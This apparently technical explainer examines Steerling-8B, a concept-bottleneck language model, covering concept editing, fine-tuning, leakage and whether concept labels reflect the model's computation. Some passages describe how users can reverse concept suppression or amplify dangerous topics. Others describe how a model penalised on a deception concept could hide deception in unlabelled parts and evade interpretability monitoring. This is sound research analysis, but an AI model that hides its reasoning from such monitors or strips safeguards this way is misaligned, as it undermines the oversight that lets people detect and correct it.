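Setting a concept's vector to zero in the weights file wouldn't change the output, because the residual would make up for the deleted vector. The concept would disappear from the explanations but still influence the text.

Changing the output head avoids this problem. If $e_c$ is the concept's vector scaled to a length of 1, a developer can replace each token's row $W_y$ with

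$$W'_y = W_y - (e_c^\top W_y)\,e_c$$

Suppose $e_c$ is (1, 0) and the row for "ISBN" is (3, 1). Removing the part of the row that lies along $e_c$ leaves (0, 1). Once every row is edited this way, neither the concept nor any part of the residual that points in the same direction adds anything to any logit. This edit requires no training.

Removing a concept this way has side effects because Steerling-8B's concept vectors overlap. Other concepts that point partly in the same direction lose that part of their effect too. The model may also still produce the topic through other concepts. Guide Labs hasn't reported testing such an edit, so a developer would have to check afterwards whether the topic is gone and whether the model's general ability has suffered. For general ability, the company's published scripts cover six standard tests.

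A developer can also make part of Guide Labs' own suppression method permanent. The method's second step lowers each token's logit by a fixed amount, so the developer can store those 100,281 amounts with the output head. As in the original method, these reductions don't depend on context.

Anyone who receives the altered model can undo either change by copying back the original output head, which is public. Comparing the old and new heads would also reveal which concept the first edit removed, because that edit changes every row by a multiple of $e_c$.

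Suppression at runtime is even easier to reverse. In the released software it is an optional setting, where a negative weight suppresses a concept and a positive one amplifies it, so a user can strengthen a dangerous topic with the control meant to weaken it. An operator can enforce suppression in a hosted service, but not on people who run the model themselves. Ordinary open models have a similar problem, since fine-tuning can remove their safety training. Labelled concepts may make safeguards easier to remove by showing people what to change.

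### Renaming and adding concepts

Renaming a concept only takes an edit to the list of labels. The model doesn't read the labels, so its output stays the same. For example, someone might rename the discovered concept "Month Names" to "Date stamps" after checking when it activates. If several versions of the list are in use, citing the concept's number along with its label makes clear which concept is meant.

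Adding a concept is more work. To add "cryptocurrency fraud", for example, a developer could:

1. Collect passages with and without the concept, and label them.
2. Run Steerling-8B on the passages, with some words blanked, and save the hidden states.
3. Train a new detector to recognise the concept in those hidden states.
4. Give the concept a vector, such as the difference between the average hidden states of the two sets of passages.

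Adding a concept this way leaves the rest of the model unchanged, so it takes little computing power. It also can't damage unsteered text, because the residual adjusts to cancel out any change. But for the same reason, the model doesn't come to depend on the new concept. The developer has in effect added a probe and a steering vector, with the same weaknesses they have in an ordinary model. The new vector may also duplicate part of "finance", so an explanation could count the same information twice. And since only 32 named concepts can be active at each position, the new one may displace another.

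To make predictions depend on the new concept, the developer would have to fine-tune the model on text with the new label and drop parts of the residual. Text labelled before the concept was added would teach the model that the concept is absent, because it lacks the new label. Madsen and colleagues list letting users extend the vocabulary as a goal for future work.

### Fine-tuning with the layer in place

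Guide Labs' instruction training shows how to fine-tune Steerling-8B without neglecting its concepts. The company labelled a public collection of conversations with its annotator and kept the four losses from earlier training. It blanked out words in both the users' messages and the replies, but trained the model to restore only the final reply. This kept the model used to blanks in its prompts, which prompt attribution requires. The named and discovered concepts still overlapped more after this training.

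The training also caused a fault unrelated to the concepts. The model sometimes filled an entire block with end-of-text tokens, working backwards from the last position. Its training examples often ended in a row of these tokens, so it had learned to predict them with high confidence. Guide Labs fixed this by forbidding the token during generation and using another marker to detect the end of a reply.

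Outside developers have to write their own training code and find a substitute for the annotator. If they have the concept descriptions, they could embed these and their own texts, then label each text with the nearest concepts. Madsen and colleagues found that a simple method of this kind works "surprisingly well", especially for common concepts. Developers could also record the original model's activations on the new texts and train the fine-tuned copy to reproduce them. That would keep the detectors stable but also preserve their mistakes.

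The developer cahlen trained *Steerling-8B Combined LoRA* without concept labels. LoRA added 19.4 million weights and left the original ones unchanged. Training on about 36 million tokens of educational texts and conversations took 3.9 hours on one RTX 5090 and used at most 17.3 GB of graphics memory. Fine-tuning all the weights would have needed about 33.6 GB for the weights and their gradients alone, more than the card has.

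According to cahlen, the fine-tuned model fully preserves steering and interpretability, but the evidence is a few sample texts. LoRA changed only the attention layers, so each concept's vector still promotes the same words. Guide Labs' label-alignment score would therefore stay the same even if the detectors had become less accurate, which could happen because they now receive different hidden states. "Finance" might start to activate on texts about sport while still promoting "loan" and "bank", and the residual would mask the error in the output. To notice such drift, a developer has to compare detection on the same labelled texts before and after fine-tuning.

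Another concern is that cahlen blanked about 85 percent of the tokens in the blocks selected for training. Guide Labs had found that training with a typical share of 80 percent lowered the model's MMLU score. There are no benchmark scores for cahlen's version, so it is unclear whether it also lost knowledge.

### Moving the layer to another model

A developer can reuse only Steerling-8B's list of concepts in another model, not its concept layer. Copying the layer won't work even if the other model's hidden states also have 4,096 numbers, because those numbers represent different things in each model. Ismail and colleagues describe the full procedure, which is to insert a new concept layer and train the whole model from scratch on labelled text.

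Leaving an existing model unchanged and training only the new layer takes less compute. The FineWeb Concept Atlas could provide the labels. For hidden states of 4,096 numbers, the detectors and vectors for its 16,790 concepts would have about 138 million parameters, few enough to train on one graphics card. But this would be another post-hoc method, because the original model would not have learned to use the concepts.

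Fine-tuning the original model together with the new layer falls between these two options. Madsen and colleagues expect "weaker guarantees" from it than from training with concepts from the start, because the model has already learned its own way to represent text. Sun and colleagues converted Llama models in roughly this way, but with far fewer concepts.

### Tracing text without the index

The released software can't search the training texts because it lacks the index and the translator network. Most of the source collections are public, so others could build their own index. Embedding the whole corpus would take very roughly 4,000 hours on one A100 processor, assuming the same efficiency as Steerling-8B's main training run.

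They wouldn't need the translator network, because an embedding model can process Steerling-8B's finished output like any other text and find similar passages in the index. The ranking would depend entirely on the embedding model, so it wouldn't show how Steerling-8B represents the text.

### What outsiders have done so far

There is little public evidence of independent use. Basu and colleagues used Steerling-8B in a study of medical cases. Morishige's test and cahlen's fine-tuned version are small individual projects, and the fine-tuned version had 26 downloads in one month. To check Guide Labs' training results, another team would have to recreate the labels and the training code and pay for the computing power.

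Some early obstacles were practical. The software officially required Python 3.13, so Morishige had to abandon a ready-made Nvidia installation that only had Python 3.12. The developer of the public demo ignored the requirement and found that the code worked on 3.12. Morishige also had to replace two supporting packages and couldn't use vLLM or llama.cpp, two popular programs for running language models. The first release didn't support the widely used Transformers library, but by June Guide Labs had added a way to load the model through it.

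Visitors to the demo could watch the model fill in blanks and could steer it with settings such as "More formal / academic". Each setting changes several concepts, which the code lists by number, with no names and no explanation of how the developer chose them. In April, the demo's page showed only a runtime error.

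## Whether the labels describe what the model computes

A label such as "Risk and Danger" can mislead in several ways. The concept may carry information the label leaves out, or the label may fit without explaining why the concept became active. The model may activate the concept wherever the label applies without relying on it. The information that matters most may also be in parts of the model that have no labels. Hardly anyone has tested for these problems, although anyone with Steerling-8B's weights can do so.

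### Labels that leave something out

Suppose half of the sports reports in a collection are about women, and so are half of the other texts. Knowing that a text is about sport then gives no clue to gender. But if the activation of "sports" averages 0.9 in reports about men and 0.7 in reports about women, the activation does give a clue. This is concept leakage, which Mahinpei and others described in 2021. According to *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026), a concept leaks information about a task if

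$$I(\hat{C}_i;\, Y) > I(C_i;\, Y)$$

Here $\hat{C}_i$ is the model's value for concept $i$, $C_i$ is the true value, and $Y$ is the correct answer to the task. The function $I$ measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If the extra information is about another concept, the paper calls it inter-concept leakage. The sports example is inter-concept leakage because "Female" is also one of Steerling-8B's labels.

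A concept can leak even if the model detects it accurately. In an example from *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025), a model encodes the name of a basketball team in the concept "young", which helps it classify a person as male. Leakage is hard to notice because it doesn't make the model's answers worse. To measure it, the paper starts with the concepts least related to the answer and compares how well their learned values and their true values predict the answer. If the learned values predict it better, the paper counts the difference as leakage.

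*Measuring What Matters* (2026) measured leakage in four designs, with one training run each. A standard concept bottleneck scored 0.052 for leakage about the task, where zero means none. A concept embedding model, which represents each concept as a list of numbers computed from the input, scored 0.098, and a probabilistic design scored 0.108. The fourth design scored 0.002, but it predicts the answer from the image rather than from its concepts. A low leakage score can therefore mean that a model hardly uses its concepts. Steerling-8B could score low for the same reason if its predictions came mostly from the discovered concepts or the residual.

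One way to detect leakage is to shuffle the concept labels among the training images and retrain the model. The shuffled labels contain no information about the images, so if the new model still classifies images well, its concept layer must be passing on information that isn't in the labels. Another way is to replace a trained model's concept values with the true ones. If accuracy falls, the model was relying on other information in its own values. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) ran both tests. Its own design showed no sign of leakage, but a rival design leaked strongly because its final step extracted information about the answer from the exact size of the activations. Koh and colleagues' knee model failed the second test when they gave the concept labels little weight.

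Rounding each concept value to 0 or 1 removes such fine differences. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) calls this an ad hoc remedy. Measurements of leakage are also uncertain. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) found that the stability of their measure depends on the classifier they use to estimate it. They worked mainly with artificial data, and none of these experiments tested Steerling-8B.

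Madsen and colleagues rely on the concept loss and teacher forcing to prevent leakage. But Guide Labs ended teacher forcing during the repair stage and left it off during instruction training, so from then on only the concept loss discouraged the model from storing extra information in its activations. The independence loss doesn't help with the sports example, because it compares the named concepts as a group with the discovered ones, and "sports" and "Female" are both named. Barbiero and colleagues point out that every model they compare relies on a loss to give its concepts their human meaning, which none of the architectures enforces.

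The open weights allow a direct test of the sports example:

1. Write many pairs of sports reports that differ only in gender, such as "She scored twice before half-time" and "He scored twice before half-time".
2. Blank the same words in both versions, leaving the pronouns visible, and record the named activations at the blanks.
3. Remove the concepts that are about gender.
4. Train a classifier to recover the gender from the remaining activations, and test it on new pairs.

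Both versions have the same topic, so the test needs no labels from the Atlas annotator. If the classifier succeeds, the labels of the concepts it relies on most will show whether there is an innocent explanation, such as a concept for women's football.

A leak may still have little effect on the output. Suppose "sports" has an activation of 0.9 in one version and 0.7 in the other, and at full activation it raises "his" by 0.5 more than "her". The leak then changes the gap between the two words by only 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. The remaining preference for "his" is the same in every text about sport, so it would be a bias in the concept's vector, which vocabulary projection can reveal.

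Madsen and colleagues report no test of this kind. The closest result comes from Basu and colleagues, who gave Steerling-8B 200 medical cases in versions that described the patient as White, Black or Hispanic. The activations of hundreds of named concepts differed significantly by race. Only 38 concepts come from Atlas's fixed list of demographic references, so many concepts outside that list must also respond to race. Some of these may have labels about ethnicity or culture, which would make the response legitimate. Basu and colleagues don't list the concepts, but anyone could repeat the comparison and read the labels.

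### Why a concept became active

Steerling-8B's 32 layers determine which concepts become active, and none of their steps is labeled. In the savings example, the layers may have combined the facts about the user's plan and represented it as dangerous. Or they may have responded to the phrase "all my savings" because it often comes before a warning. In both cases, the concept layer would show that "Risk and Danger" contributed. The difference matters to an auditor because a model that relies on the phrase will fail when someone describes a dangerous plan in other words.

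Guide Labs concedes this point. Its prompt attributions help a little by showing which words affected the output, but not how.

Basu and colleagues used the ordinary language model Qwen 2.5 7B to identify medical cases that needed urgent action. At each layer, they converted the hidden states into scores for words such as "emergency" and "ambulance". Even at the last layer, these words had an average rank of about 13,000 out of 152,000 in the cases that the model handled correctly. But probes trained on the same layers separated urgent from harmless cases with an AUC of up to 98.2 percent. So the hidden states contained information about urgency that hardly appeared in these word scores, and a list of named concepts could miss information in the same way.

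The probe result is probably inflated, though. Physicians wrote half of the cases, and 66 percent of those were urgent, compared with 6 percent of the other half, which were real patient messages. A probe that could only tell which half a case came from would have an AUC of about 83 percent.

Steerling-8B's named concepts help researchers study the earlier layers by giving them labelled targets to trace. Researchers could start by blanking out one word of the prompt at a time, as in prompt attribution, but measure the change in a concept's activation instead of a logit. If the activation of "Risk and Danger" falls from 0.9 to 0.3 without "all" but only to 0.85 without "stock", the concept responds mainly to "all".

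The next step would be to compare texts that share the suspicious words but not the danger, such as "She put all her savings into one stock" and "She put all her savings statements into one folder". If "Risk and Danger" is equally active after both, it probably responds to the wording. If it is active only after the stock sentence, researchers can copy the numbers the model computes at one position and layer for that sentence into its run on the folder sentence. If this switches the concept on, the relevant information is present at that layer. This method, called activation patching, narrows down where the model distinguishes the two cases, but working out how it does so would still require ordinary post-hoc research on the layers. Madsen and colleagues report no such tracing.

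### Labels that fit but do little

A forum critic of Steerling-8B objects to training activations to match labels at all, because this may produce a model that looks interpretable even though the concepts in its explanations have no effect on its decisions. This is an old worry in AI safety. When developers train a model to do well on a test of its inner workings, a good result no longer shows that the inner workings are good.

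The residual makes up for any error in the concepts, which weakens the reply that the concepts lie on the path to the output. The same would be true if someone froze an ordinary language model and trained a concept layer with a residual on top of it. Answering the critic therefore requires evidence that training made the output head depend on the concepts.

Some evidence supports the critic. In Guide Labs' small test of teacher forcing, the model predicted text equally well whether or not its concepts matched their labels.

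The best evidence for the reply comes from removing the residual from the released model. Guide Labs charts the results on several benchmarks and reports "only a small effect". If the concepts did nothing useful, the model should have failed without the residual. The objection therefore fails for the named and discovered concepts taken together, at least on those benchmarks.

It could still be true of the named concepts alone. The discovered concepts might be doing nearly all the work, as they did in the one sentence that Morishige measured. To find out, researchers would have to remove the parts separately:

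| What reaches the output head | What good performance would show | Published result for Steerling-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Named and discovered concepts | The model doesn't need the residual | Small effect on several benchmarks |
| Named concepts and residual | The model doesn't need the discovered concepts | None |
| Discovered concepts and residual | The model doesn't need the named concepts | None |
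| Named concepts only | The labels fixed before training cover most of what the model uses | None |

In each case, any part that stays has to keep its original value. The tests should include writing longer texts as well as answering multiple-choice questions.

If the model performs poorly without the discovered concepts, some of the damage might come from running the output head under conditions less like those in training. Residual dropout prepared the head for a missing residual, and Madsen and colleagues list a 10 percent dropout rate for the named concepts in the main run, but they list none for the discovered concepts.

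The natural way to test a single concept is to predict the effect of an edit, make the edit, and compare the result with the prediction. At one position and with a fixed residual, the prediction has to be right, so this test mainly checks the software for errors. Madsen and colleagues list this comparison among their checks for an interpretable model but report no results from it.

Predicting how often a word appears is more informative. Suppose "risk" has a probability of 20 percent at some blank, and "Risk and Danger" contributes 1.5 to its logit and nothing to the other words. Removing the concept should lower the probability to about 5 percent. Researchers could make such predictions for many blanks, let the model write the texts, and count the words. They would need two comparison groups, one with no edit and one with a different concept removed whose contribution is equally large. If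 removing "Risk and Danger" reduces warnings no more than removing the other concept does, its label gives little information about its role in the text.

Basu and colleagues ran the only published outside test that edits concepts in the released model to correct its mistakes. Steerling-8B had to say whether a patient's case needed urgent action. For each case, the team picked the 20 named concepts whose activations differed most between urgent cases that the model had detected and ones it had missed. They set these concepts to various values and compared the answers with those from editing 20 random concepts. These are the results for the 132 urgent cases written by physicians:

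| Edit | Missed cases corrected (of 85) | Detected cases lost (of 47) | Cases detected afterwards (of 132) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant concepts set to zero | 17 | 25 | 39 |
| Relevant concepts set to high values from detected cases | 19 | 24 | 42 |
| Random concepts set to zero | 26 | 29 | 44 |

Editing the relevant concepts did no better than editing random ones. Basu and colleagues conclude that the concepts contribute negligibly to the model's computation, and they point out that 99.92 percent of activations were below 0.01. But the design lets at most 32 of the 33,732 named concepts contribute at each position, so about 99.9 percent should be inactive, and the few active ones may still matter a great deal.

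The random edits suggest that chance variation between runs may explain the result. Nearly all randomly chosen concepts are already inactive, so setting 20 of them to zero should change almost nothing, yet 55 of the 132 answers changed. The original answers involved random sampling, and the team specifies non-random generation only for two of the methods it tried on Qwen. Steerling-8B detected 36 percent of these cases at first. If it answered every case again with the same chance of success, it would correct about 30 misses and lose about 30 detections, close to the 26 and 29 that the team found. Most of the changes may therefore be due to chance, and a second run without edits would have shown whether they were.

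The task was also a poor fit for the model. Across all 400 cases, Steerling-8B flagged 35 percent of the urgent ones and 30 percent of the harmless ones, so it could barely tell them apart. Editing concepts can't give a model an ability it lacks. Basu and colleagues also don't say whether the residual stayed fixed. Their result is a warning that relevant labels don't guarantee useful control, but it is weak evidence that the labels are wrong.

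The critic's worry would become more serious if Guide Labs carried out a plan, suggested by Madsen and colleagues, to reward a model for the concepts it uses to reach a decision. So far, the company has trained concepts mainly to describe text, and a model gets no reward for leaving the finance concept inactive on a text about finance. But if developers penalised a concept for deception, the model could avoid the penalty either by becoming more honest or by representing deception through discovered concepts or the residual, and the named concept would be inactive in both cases.

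### What has no name

Steerling-8B may represent important things outside its named concepts, even though nobody trained it to. Only eight of its labels come from a list about alignment, and the others mostly describe topics and style. If the model plans a sentence or gives an answer that conflicts with information in its hidden states, the labels may not cover either case.

Guide Labs answers that coverage is high and that people can examine the discovered concepts one by one. But the residual can determine an answer even when its share is small. Suppose the choice is between "yes" and "no", and the concepts contribute 6 to the logit of each. The residual adds 0.8 to "yes" and subtracts 0.2 from "no". Measured by absolute size, the concepts account for 88 percent of the contributions to "yes" and 97 percent of those to "no". Yet the residual raises the probability of "yes" from 50 to 73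 percent.

So a test for missing concepts should look at the difference between two possible answers, $a$ and $b$. This difference splits exactly among the three parts:

$$\ell_a - \ell_b = \hat{k}^\top(W_a - W_b) + \hat{u}^\top(W_a - W_b) + \varepsilon^\top(W_a - W_b)$$

Here $\hat{k}$ is the sum of the named concepts, $\hat{u}$ is the sum of the discovered ones, and $\varepsilon$ is the residual.

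To apply this to deception, researchers could choose simple questions that Steerling-8B usually answers correctly and ask each one with two different prompts. One prompt would begin with several correct answers, and the other with deliberately wrong answers, so that the model continues the pattern. For each question where the model switches to a wrong answer, they could calculate which part of the sum caused the switch. If the discovered concepts or the residual mostly caused it, someone who read only the named concepts would have missed it. If the named concepts caused it, the researchers could check whether those concepts' labels have anything to do with falsehood. Imitating wrong answers is much simpler than deceiving someone for a purpose, so a good result wouldn't prove that the concepts could reveal real deception.

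Planning may be easier to study in Steerling-8B than in most language models, because it calculates concept activations for every blank in a block of 64 tokens before it fills any of them. Researchers could record the activations at the last few blanks and check how well they predict the words that eventually appear there. Testing the named concepts, the discovered concepts and the residual separately would show which of them contain information about text the model has not yet written.

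Madsen and colleagues treat the current vocabulary as a first attempt. They say its concepts are "mostly describing the content of training document segments" and expect later vocabularies to grow and adapt. But a larger vocabulary helps only if someone can label the new concepts in text, which is hard for an intention such as deception.

People can also name discovered concepts after training, but it's unclear whether the same concepts would reappear if Guide Labs trained the model again from a different random start. Madsen and colleagues report no such comparison. Comparing the later versions of Steerling-8B wouldn't answer this, because they all continue the same main run. Outsiders would need Guide Labs' training code and a lot of computing power to do a second main run.

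With less compute, researchers could freeze the released model's 32 layers and train two new concept layers on the same labelled text, each from a different random start. They could then measure how closely each concept's contributions to, say, 10,000 tokens agree between the two versions. Strong agreement for the named concepts would mean that the labels largely determine how a prediction splits among concepts. For the discovered concepts, researchers would first have to match each one with its most similar counterpart, as Paulo and Belrose did for autoencoder features. If few had a good match, a name for a discovered concept would often describe an accident of one training run. This experiment can't show whether the 32 layers would represent text differently after a second full training run.
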